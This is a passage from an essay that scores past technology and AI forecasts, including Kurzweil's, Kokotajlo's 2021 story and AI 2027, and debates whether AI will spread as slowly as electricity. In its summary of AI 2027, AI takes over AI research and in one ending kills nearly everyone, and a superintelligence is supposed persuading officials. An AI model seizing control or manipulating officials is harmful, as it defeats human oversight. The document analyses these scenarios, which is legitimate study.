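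Strict scoring can also hide a success. Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use by 2019. Luu scored this as false because both halves had to be true. But neural networks were in wide use by then, and a commenter on *assessing kurzweil the results* thinks most people in 1999 would have dismissed the idea. That half of the prediction matters more to a reader interested in AI than most of the others on the list.

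The choice of forecasters also affects the result. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, several of whom were too vague to score. Among those scored besides Kurzweil, the physicist Michio Kaku got 3 per cent of his predictions right and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10 per cent. Well-known futurists may owe their fame to bold claims, which usually fail. Luu then added some people remembered for good predictions, and acknowledged that this could bias the comparison. The software engineer Steve Yegge got about 50 per cent of his predictions from 2004 right, and the economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his bets. Caplan mostly bets against other people's unlikely claims, so his perfect record is weak evidence that he could foresee a major change. But Yegge did foresee some major changes, and Luu thinks this was because he knew his field in detail and criticised his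 own mistakes. Luu, the strictest of these scorers, therefore does not consider forecasting hopeless.

### The idol of prediction

Francis Bacon listed "idols", or habits of thought that lead people astray, and Ihde adds four for the debate about posthumans. One is the "idol of prediction", a misplaced faith in forecasts such as those of Moravec and Kurzweil. Among other evidence, he cites the failed promise of atomic cars that would run for 500,000 miles without refuelling, and a survey of 1,500 predictions about technology from 1890 to 1940, which he takes from the historian David Nye. Fewer than a third of those predictions came true. When a critic replied that these were good odds, Ihde answered that tossing a penny gives 50 per cent.

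A penny toss is the wrong comparison because a forecaster who names a future invention is choosing from far more than two possibilities, most of which will never exist. Someone who picked the winner in a third of ten-horse races would be doing more than three times as well as chance. Nobody knows how often chance alone would produce a correct forecast of an invention, so Nye's number alone does not show whether the forecasters had any skill.

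Some of Ihde's examples also count against sceptics. He quotes Lord Kelvin, who said in 1895 that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible, and the computer executive Ken Olson, who said in 1977 that nobody would have reason to want a computer at home. Both men expected too little change, so if their errors are grounds for distrusting predictions, they are grounds for distrusting predictions that little will change.

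Ihde has a better argument about consequences. He points out that Nye's survey covered only whether people would invent a technology, not how they would use it or what would go wrong. One of his examples is the Internet, whose lack of central control had effects that its designers had not planned. This agrees with the impression in *Futurism's Track Record* that futurists do worst at predicting social consequences. Ihde's argument gives more reason to doubt detailed descriptions of life after superintelligence than to doubt forecasts that someone will build it.

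He also denies that a machine beat Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's programmers adjusted it between games, so in Ihde's view Kasparov lost to a team of people and a machine. One could describe the Riemann proof the same way, since Alpöge guided the approach. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Ihde's description is accurate for the 1997 match, but it does little to support the sceptics of 1968. Simon and Newell's chess forecast did not require the computer to play without help from programmers, and ordinary chess programs now beat every human player without anyone adjusting them between games.

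### What a hit rate of 40 per cent implies

Suppose that 40 per cent of a forecaster's surprising claims have come true, roughly the rate that Armstrong and colleagues found for Kurzweil's ten-year predictions. How impressive this is depends on how likely well-informed people would have thought the claims without the forecaster. If they would have given each claim a 10 per cent chance, learning that the forecaster had made it should raise its odds sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3. If they would have given it a 40 per cent chance anyway, the forecast should not change the odds.

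The same calculation applies to a new forecast. If the forecaster now predicts something that well-informed people give a 1 per cent chance, and the prediction is as strong evidence as before, the odds rise from 1:99 to 6:99, a probability of about 6 per cent. A good record on moderately surprising claims should therefore make people take a wild claim several times more seriously than they otherwise would, but it should not persuade them that the claim is 40 per cent likely.

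Nobody recorded what well-informed people expected of Kurzweil's predictions in 1999, and scorers who try to reconstruct it already know the outcomes. One volunteer thought it obvious that China would become a powerful economic player, but another participant in the discussion of *assessing kurzweil the results* replied that its growth could have stalled, as Japan's had. A third suggested asking non-experts which of Kurzweil's new predictions they agreed with and comparing the results ten years later. Rennie looked for evidence from the time instead. He notes that admirers praise Kurzweil for predicting in 1990 that people would use networked computers for everyday tasks, although in 1987 the French were already doing so on almost three million terminals.

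Kurzweil's accuracy fell sharply between his predictions for 2009 and those for 2019, so a score of 40 per cent over ten years is a poor guide to his predictions for 2045. A scenario that combines several claims is also less likely than any one of them. If it needs three independent claims to come true, each with a 40 per cent chance, its chance is 6.4 per cent (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). Many of Kurzweil's claims depend on the same trends in computing, so they are more likely to succeed or fail together, and the true figure would be higher.

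These records are a reason to doubt a particular date or a detailed scenario, but a 40 per cent chance of a major change is far too high to ignore. We can also learn little from them about forecasts that are merely late, because most scorers treat a prediction that comes true five years late the same as one that never comes true. Few of the twentieth-century forecasters stated a probability, so we cannot tell whether Asimov would have been surprised to get half of his predictions wrong. Many people who have forecast AI since 2021 did state one, so we can check their confidence as well as their dates.

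## Forecasts of AI made since 2021 and how they fared

In August 2021, fifteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, published a story about the next five years of AI. Most of the twentieth-century forecasters had named an invention and a date, but Kokotajlo described language models, chip factories, propaganda and the stock market year by year. Readers can therefore compare how well he foresaw the technology with how well he foresaw its effects on society.

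### Kokotajlo's story of 2022 to 2026

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* by describing the most plausible 2022 he could think of, then assuming it had happened and moving on to 2023. He expected events to diverge from the story quickly, and challenged anyone who later mocked its errors to produce an equally detailed story they had written in 2021.

Kokotajlo expected the large companies to have models trained on images as well as text by 2022, tuned to work as chatbots. In 2023 the biggest models would cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. In 2024 some models would write notes to themselves as they worked, but would often drift off topic. By 2025 developers would focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them run longer before they answered, in groups that passed work to one another. Kokotajlo called these groups "bureaucracies", and developers now call them agent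 frameworks. Such a system would match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, and the same methods would produce useful AI assistants in 2026.

The social predictions were darker. Governments, political campaigns and websites would use AI to find out which messages changed people's opinions and then produce more of them. By 2026 the internet would have split into four territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots, and many would treat them as friends. The stock market would be booming, but AI would not yet have sped up world economic growth.

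Kokotajlo reviewed the results in an interview with the magazine Asterisk, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He had foreseen each step from programs that predict text to chatbots, then to models that reason in writing, and then to agents, though he felt he had been lucky with the exact years. He admitted that he had overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories and had "basically missed" on propaganda. He had also expected developers to train agents on games, but they used problems in coding, mathematics and web research.

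An independent grader had already checked the predictions for 2022 through 2024 in *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025). The grader found 7 of 9 predictions totally correct for 2022, 5 of 10 for 2023, and 7 of 16 for 2024. Predictions further ahead were less accurate, as with Kurzweil's, but only 7 of the 35 were totally wrong.

### Was the social half wrong?

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call Kokotajlo's technical predictions "eerily accurate" and his social ones "overall not directionally correct". They use the contrast to argue against technological determinism. They think social effects emerge from complicated interactions between people and a technology, so nobody can work them out from the technology alone. Some individual predictions do not fit the split between accurate technical forecasts and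 inaccurate social ones.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| **Technical and industrial** | |
| Chatbots built on large models, 2022 | Right |
| Models improve by running longer and working in groups, 2025 | Right |
| Useful AI assistants, 2026 | Right |
| Expert-level Diplomacy, 2025 | Happened in 2022, in a narrower form |
| No substantially bigger models, 2024 | Wrong |
| Agents learn their skills from games, 2025–26 | Wrong |
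| The chip shortage eases, 2024 | Wrong |
| **Social, economic and political** | |
| Revenue covers training costs within a year or so, 2023 | Right |
| The United States and China fight over chips, 2024 | Right, but it began in 2022 |
| Safety researchers' traps for AI give alarming but disputed results, 2025 | Right |
| Hundreds of millions talk regularly to chatbots, 2026 | Right, and too low |
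| No visible acceleration of world growth, 2026 | Right so far |
| Chatbots talk freely about their feelings, 2026 | Partly right |
| AI propaganda transforms politics, 2024–26 | Apparently wrong |
| The internet splits into four territories, 2026 | Wrong |

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that revenue and user numbers measure how far a technology has spread, not how it affects people. But Kokotajlo also predicted some of the effects on people well. They say AI companions surprised most observers, but he had written about people befriending chatbots, and even about a stereotype of the lonely man whose only friend is a chatbot he believes to be conscious. Their verdict fits his account of propaganda, which makes up much of what his essay says about society, better than it fits the rest.

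The misses also all depended on decisions by a small number of organisations. Kokotajlo told Collier that in 2021 many technology companies seemed openly left-wing and moderated their sites accordingly. He assumed they would continue with better tools and that conservatives would build their own internet. Instead, Elon Musk bought Twitter, heavy moderation went out of fashion, and some companies switched to supporting Donald Trump. Nobody could have predicted these events from the abilities of language models. Kokotajlo also mentioned in passing that Kamala Harris would be elected in 2024, but Trump won.

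Decisions like these also explain one of the technical misses. Most video games are visual, so an AI has to process many images to play them. That is expensive, and a chatbot that could play along with its user would bring in little extra money. Kokotajlo said he should have done some simple calculations about the business. Companies had better reasons to train agents to write code. As with the air tyre, money and customers helped decide which version of the technology people built, and Kokotajlo, who considered only what was technically possible, chose the wrong one. He was still right that agents would arrive and right about when they would.

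His record therefore gives some support to the determinist claim that technology follows a predictable path, but counts against the claim that technology then organises society. The support is limited because the path was predictable during five years when investors kept paying for larger computers. If they had stopped, the technical predictions would have failed for a social reason.

The verdict on propaganda is also less secure than the others. Neither Kokotajlo nor Collier had data on how much AI-written material sways voters, since people who run fake-account networks don't publish their results and the platforms share little. Kokotajlo thinks the effect could be negligible, or as large as he predicted without anyone having noticed. That part of the social forecast therefore remains unscored. The forecast of a divided internet is easier to judge, because everyone would have seen the split.

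### Larger samples

People remember Kokotajlo's essay because it did well, and others may have written scenarios that everyone has forgotten. Surveys avoid this problem because the organisers choose the questions and the forecasters before anyone knows the answers. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. They were mostly early in their careers and expected rapid progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

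| Measure | Around the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
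| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less surprising than it looks, because at about the time people were answering, OpenAI announced a model that scored 24 per cent. The forecasters were still close on most benchmarks, but they were much less accurate on revenue and public concern. Companies earned almost twice as much as expected, and public concern rose far less.

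Part of the revenue error came from an out-of-date starting figure. The three companies were probably earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. But even a forecaster who knew this and expected revenue to triple, the high end of what many respondents assumed, would have predicted $19.2 billion. The survey is therefore evidence that social and economic effects are harder to predict than test scores. It does not support the common complaint that enthusiasts always exaggerate how useful AI will be.

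In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but Todd suggests that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well.

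In August 2025 Todd himself expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030, but it had reached 94 per cent by September 2026. Most of his forecasting panel gave figures below his 32 per cent. The survey's 421 enthusiasts had predicted a score above 32 per cent for the end of 2025, and their prediction was correct. This suggests that a survey's accuracy can depend as much on who answers it as on how carefully they reason.

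Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. In October 2026, Todd credited AI with solving one the month before, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another problem of that class, came after Todd's article. Most researchers in 2024 were decades too late, the opposite of the error Simon and Newell had made about a mathematical theorem. Adding years to every forecast, a lesson someone might have drawn from the older record, would have made the 2024 estimates even less accurate.

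Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated how fast AI's abilities and revenue would grow. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he thinks they were right.

Short-range forecasts don't always do well. The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the following year and grades them in the next edition. Of 69 made between 2018 and 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. The same people choose and grade the predictions, so the 48 per cent success rate could reflect either weak forecasting or bold predictions.

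### Cotra's birthday party

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who works on AI forecasting, came third among the 421 forecasters. But she forecast revenue of $17 billion, little more than half the actual figure, and overestimated AI's progress on nearly every benchmark. For 2026 she based her forecasts on ordinary tasks instead. In January she chose five that she thought AI had an 80 per cent chance of managing by December, and five harder ones that she gave a 20 per cent chance.

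She reported on her blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that by 13 August AI had beaten a Pokémon game about as quickly as a ten-year-old would and had solved every problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. She thought it could probably also make a simple computer novel with two hours of play. She could not tell whether it could organise a child's birthday party for 20 guests, because nobody had publicly shown it doing so, but a wedding for 100 was clearly beyond it. Of the harder tasks, she thought AI had arguably completed only the research paper in mathematics or theoretical computer science, since it had found the proofs but still wrote badly.

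Overall, Cotra judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted. She cautioned that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. More generally, the forecasts that are easiest to grade tend to cover the abilities that improve fastest. A developer can train a model on mathematics by rewarding it whenever a program confirms the answer, but can't train it to plan weddings this way because no program can confirm that a wedding went well.

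### A scenario running slightly late

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) compared the scenario's first months with events and estimated a pace for each measure, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario. The overall pace was about 0.65, which Lifland and Kokotajlo raised to 0.75 in July. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) put it between 0.7 and 0.9. An event that the scenario placed 24 months ahead would take about 37 months at a pace of 0.65, or 27 at 0.9.

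These figures depend on how the graders combine the measures. In February, averaging the categories gave 58 to 66 per cent of the scenario's pace. Averaging the 15 separate predictions gave 75 per cent, and their median was 84 per cent, but seven of the 15 were about computing power. The graders also wrote the scenario, though they published their misses. For example, they had predicted a best score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5 per cent.

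The contrast between technical and social accuracy appears again. Lifland and colleagues call public attention to AI their biggest predictive error, but they wonder whether they chose a bad measure of it. A person can worry a great deal about AI and still tell a pollster that the economy is the country's biggest problem. *AI 2027* also has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects, which had not happened. Revenue, also a social outcome, ran ahead of the scenario. According to Todd, the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

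### What five good years can show

In a later comment on *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo disclosed that AI takes over the world in his unfinished draft for 2027. He did so because many readers who thought advanced AI was more than 20 years away had told him the published part seemed about right. He argued that they had not thought it through, since the AI abilities in his story were already close to those needed to speed up AI research, and he invited them to name an obstacle he had missed. Their reaction also shows that people with very different long-run expectations could agree about the years to 2026, so the accuracy of his forecast for those years cannot tell us who was right about the long run.

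In the survey on 2025, Epoch AI likewise found that people who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 forecast about as accurately as people who expected it later. Two forecasters may both expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but disagree about whether superintelligence will follow, because one of them thinks benchmarks measure little of what matters.

An invented example shows how much a good forecast should change someone's mind. Suppose that in 2021 a reader considered three possibilities for the years up to 2035, and that only one of them, that AI was about to stall, made the pace of progress since then unlikely.

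| Possibility | Probability in 2021 | Chance of the progress seen by 2026 | Probability in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI soon stalls | 50% | 10% | 14% |
| Steady progress, no superintelligence | 30% | 60% | 51% |
| Superintelligence | 20% | 60% | 34% |

She should now think superintelligence considerably more likely than before, because a rival possibility has been almost ruled out. But steady progress without superintelligence is still one and a half times as likely as superintelligence. To change that ratio, she would need evidence that is more likely if one of the two is true than if the other is, such as whether AI systems that do research speed up the development of later ones.

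A trend can also hold for a long time and then slow down or speed up. World population growth peaked only eight years after von Foerster's group published their curve. Todd says his forecasts were too low partly because AI progress had sped up in 2024 and he half expected it to return to the older, slower trend.

One incorrect number can also make an otherwise sound model's forecast badly wrong. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a review of Cotra's earlier forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. According to the review, Cotra was close on company spending and the price of computation, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year, when the true rate was 200 per cent. Over five years, algorithms improve less than fourfold at the first rate and 243-fold at the second. This error made her forecast much too slow, and an equally large overestimate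 would have made it much too fast.

Some claims about superintelligence are also hard to score. The survey's question about whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from AI persuasion couldn't be scored because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. Another commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* points out that the claim that a model is "aligned", meaning that it reliably has the aims its developers intended, can't be graded this way until something goes badly wrong. Forecasters can build an excellent record on revenue and test scores without anyone learning whether they are right about alignment.

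Kokotajlo and Collier disagreed about how much the success of Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts should raise confidence in his later ones. Like Davidson, Kokotajlo complained that economists who rule out very fast growth would also have ruled out the industrial revolution. Collier replied that people at almost any moment in history would have been correct to predict that they would not live through such a revolution. Both are right. Predicting that no such change is coming is nearly always correct, but it fails on the occasions that matter most. Kokotajlo's good record from 2021 to 2026 is a reason to listen to his arguments that this is such an occasion, though he agreed that *AI 2027* required more technological transitions than his first story and was in that respect harder to get right.

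Kokotajlo's dates have moved considerably in response to recent news. He forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, a step well short of superintelligence. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that his median date had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. In August the three also each gave a range they thought 80 per cent likely to contain the date, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. All three used the same model and much the same evidence, but Kokotajlo's range ended in April 2030, Halstead's in January 2050 and Lifland's in October 2070.

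## Whether AI will spread as slowly as electricity did

Kokotajlo and his colleagues care about when AI takes over coding because they expect AI research to speed up sharply soon afterwards. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, describes how that could happen. Their best-known opponents, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, cite the history of earlier technologies and expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, even if its abilities keep improving quickly.

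### The scenario in *AI 2027*

The scenario follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that trains AI to help with AI research. In early 2026 its model Agent-1 lets the company improve its algorithms 50 per cent faster than it could without AI. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027, and Chinese spies steal it in February. In March thousands of copies of Agent-2 help to find new training methods, which produce Agent-3, a better coder than any person. During 2027 AI surpasses all humans at all tasks. In one ending, OpenBrain slows down and a small group of people keeps control. In the other, it races on and AI eventually kills nearly everyone.

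The scenario puts numbers on Good's recursive self-improvement, including its limits. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which the scenario equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. That is equivalent to hiring 1.5 million coders, yet OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because other parts of the research become bottlenecks and each extra coder helps less. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress, and more computing power accounts for the rest. If computing power keeps growing at its old pace, overall progress is 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 times as fast.

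A very large speed-up would also soon exhaust the possible improvements. Suppose human researchers could halve the cost of training a certain kind of model every year and would reach the limit in five to ten years. At 100 times that pace, the cost would halve every 3.65 days and reach the limit in 18 to 37 days. The scenario therefore requires a limit far above human ability, not endless growth. Past growth cannot show whether the limit is that high, just as it could not settle the dispute between Kurzweil and Modis.

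Kokotajlo and his co-authors mostly extended existing trends through the end of 2026. For 2027 they had to estimate how much AI would speed up AI research, and they thought progress that year might be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. They considered the year in the title most likely, although their median dates were somewhat later. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

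### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* two weeks after *AI 2027*. They call AI "normal" because they think it belongs with electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually while people remained in control of them. They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Narayanan's slides for a talk on the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each stage and list what slows it down.

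| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | A method that usually works may still be too unreliable to sell |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps for themselves | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Highly personalised software | Organisations, laws and customs have to change |

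The early stages also depend on the later ones, because developers learn from what goes wrong in use. The chess program AlphaZero learned to beat every human within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could put them on real roads only a little at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor think most important work resembles driving more than chess. Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of their essay, quotes their example of a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its maker's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals.

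They are also wary of test scores. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam, but the exam rewards memorisation, which language models are good at, and differs from lawyers' daily work.

Their main claim is that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when researchers develop it, and that many obstacles to deployment lie outside the AI system. Air traffic controllers, for instance, still use mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. A more capable AI would not by itself change the institutions responsible. This is the objection that outcomes depend on society rather than technology, and it applies more to how quickly AI affects the world than to how quickly AI research advances.

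Newman reduces the essay to a prediction that developers have no fast route to AI so general and intelligent that it stops behaving like earlier technologies, and a choice by people to keep supervising AI even when it would be cheaper not to. Economic history can support the prediction, but it cannot guarantee that people will keep supervising AI.

### How factories changed over to electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David made famous in 1990. Economists were then puzzled that computers had not raised measured productivity, and David pointed out that electricity had once been just as slow to raise it. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* repeats his figures. The light bulb dates from 1879, but by about 1900 only 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied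 less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain why electricity spread slowly. In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned heavy overhead shafts, and belts carried power from them to the machines. Factory owners at first simply added electric motors to this equipment. In this arrangement, called group drive, each motor turned one section of shafting, which drove a group of machines, so the layout of the building stayed much the same.

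Under the later unit drive system, each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, on a single floor, in a lighter building whose walls no longer had to support the shafts. Materials moved through the plant faster, and workers could alter one department without stopping the others. Most of the gain came from this new kind of factory, and only a small part came from cheaper power.

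Electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from just over 50 per cent in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Over the same decade, total factor productivity in manufacturing, which is output relative to the labour and capital used, grew by more than 5 per cent a year, after about three decades of growth below 1 per cent a year. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries.

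The old factories still worked, so replacing them early would have lost their owners money. Electricity from power companies became much cheaper only after about 1914, partly because political changes let the companies escape control by town governments and build regional networks. Labour also became scarce when the First World War, and then new laws, ended mass immigration from Europe. By the 1920s industrial wages had risen 50 to 70 per cent relative to general prices. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer, which suited the new plants, where an unreliable worker could disrupt the whole flow of production. David and Wright therefore reject a purely technological explanation of the boom.

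Their account supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a technology can exist for forty years before it does much for productivity. But some causes of that delay do not apply to AI. A firm that wants to use a chatbot does not have to demolish a building or wait for a power line, because its staff already have computers. It does still have to reorganise work. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, David later defended the comparison between electricity and computers against sceptics who thought they had little in common, and stressed the further inventions firms need before a new technology shows up in productivity figures.

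The historian David Edgerton generalises the point in *The Shock of the Old* (2006). He complains that most histories of technology are about invention. They date a technology to its first appearance and pay little attention to the period when most people use it. The German army that invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 is remembered for its tanks, but it also relied on hundreds of thousands of horses. Edgerton wants historians to ask who used a technology, how much, and what they would have used without it. By that standard, we learn little from a model's score on a legal exam until we know what lawyers do with the model. But a history of use also has to include uses that no institution planned or approved, and AI has many of those.

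### The quickest adopters

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to the essay, Alexander and his co-authors argue that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious institutions, and that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor in the 2010s had to hold meetings, pay a software company, connect the tool to its computers and train its doctors. A doctor today can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask whether anything is missing, without the hospital's involvement. The reply cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

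Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures don't show what people use AI for. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but it counted software that transcribes dictated notes. In 2024, about 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before. The questions in these surveys differ too much to tell which result is closer to the truth. Still, a doctor who has consulted a chatbot a few times has changed her work much less than a factory owner who moved every machine.

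Alexander and his co-authors also question whether AI must learn as slowly as self-driving cars did. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so learning to drive does not inherently take decades. This is a good argument against treating two decades as a necessary delay. But a teenager starts with about sixteen years' experience of roads, objects and other people, and nobody yet knows how easily an AI could acquire the equivalent.

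Their most important argument is that the scenario mainly requires adoption by AI companies, the government and the military, not by doctors or drivers. AI companies face little regulation, know their own models better than anyone, and already use the newest ones. If AI speeds up research inside such a company, slow adoption in hospitals would not delay superintelligence. They add that a superintelligence could then help remove the remaining barriers, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. This step assumes much of what Narayanan and Kapoor deny. Air traffic control, for example, remains out of date even though people are capable of designing a better system.

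### How much Americans use AI

Both sides discuss a national survey from August 2024, which found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, but used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. The economists who run the survey now repeat it every quarter. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) puts use among adults aged 18 to 64 at 54.6 per cent. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) and Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* give more recent figures.

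| Measure | August 2024 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 40% | – | 60.8% |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | – | 45.2% | 40.5% |
| Share of all working hours spent using it | 0.5–3.5% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Working time saved | – | 2.2% | 2.1% |

AI use has clearly grown in two years, and the share of working hours is now above the top of the 2024 range. But use at work fell between May and August 2026, to about its November 2025 level. A single quarter's fall may be due to chance or the summer holidays, but it is a reason to be cautious about the claim by Alexander and his co-authors that their own adoption figures were "the lowest they will ever be".

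If workers who use AI work average hours, they spend about 13 per cent of their time on it (5.3 divided by 40.5), or roughly five hours in a 40-hour week. If everyone turned the time saved into extra output, the economy would produce about 2 per cent more than it would without AI. That is a respectable gain, about as much as output per hour grew in the past year from all causes, but it is far from explosive growth.

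Workers vary widely around these averages. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that more than 80 per cent of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40 per cent have at least half. The working paper of the same title by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) calls this "widespread but shallow", and notes that people who do very similar work often differ in whether they use AI. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 adults, found that 55 per cent of workers do not use AI regularly, while 9 per cent report saving a full working day or more each week. This small group accounts for over half of the total time saved.

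Narayanan and Kapoor can point to the low average, while Alexander and his co-authors can point to the small group of heavy users. Whether others have to keep up with that group depends on competition. A software company whose rivals work twice as fast may have to copy them or close, but few hospitals close because another hospital has better software. Competition can also waste the gains. If lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to write more, neither client is better off, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect many such arms races in law and scientific research.

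Conclusions about how widely AI has spread can also vary greatly with the question asked. Wham (2026), writing for a technology industry association, reports in *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* that 75 per cent of adults have used generative AI and 30 per cent use it every day. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* that 28 per cent of employees use AI at least weekly.

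According to the Harvard University tracker, generative AI took a third as long as personal computers to reach about 44 per cent of workers. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to this kind of comparison in their essay, because a computer cost far more than a chatbot and people may have used their computers for more hours. A fair comparison would count hours of use for both.

### The restatement and the joint statement

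In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor clarified their position. A company can now release a new ability to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but they call this deployment and distinguish it from diffusion, which also requires people to use the ability and change how they work. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day.

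They did concede that there is a good reason AI feels faster than earlier technologies. People who wanted the internet in the 1990s had to wait until they could afford a computer, then put up with slow connections and few websites, so they learned to use it gradually. A new AI tool reaches everyone at once, and each person has to decide immediately whether to use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also said that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis, because it concerns AI's effects and not its abilities. On this reading, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not evidence against it. This is consistent, but it means that almost nothing AI companies announce could count against the thesis until the effects arrive. They do say that recursive self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong, but they doubt that it would lead to superintelligence,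 since better technical design cannot remove bottlenecks outside the system.

Two months later, Narayanan and Kapoor joined Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen in a statement that the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini had drafted. The statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, defines "strong AGI" as something like "humans in the cloud", meaning systems that learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply. Both groups agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it would not be one if developers built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade.

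The remaining disagreement is whether that will happen. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033, each two to four years later than their estimates when they published *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think anyone can build it in a laboratory, because a system could learn to do everything people do only by doing it in the world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

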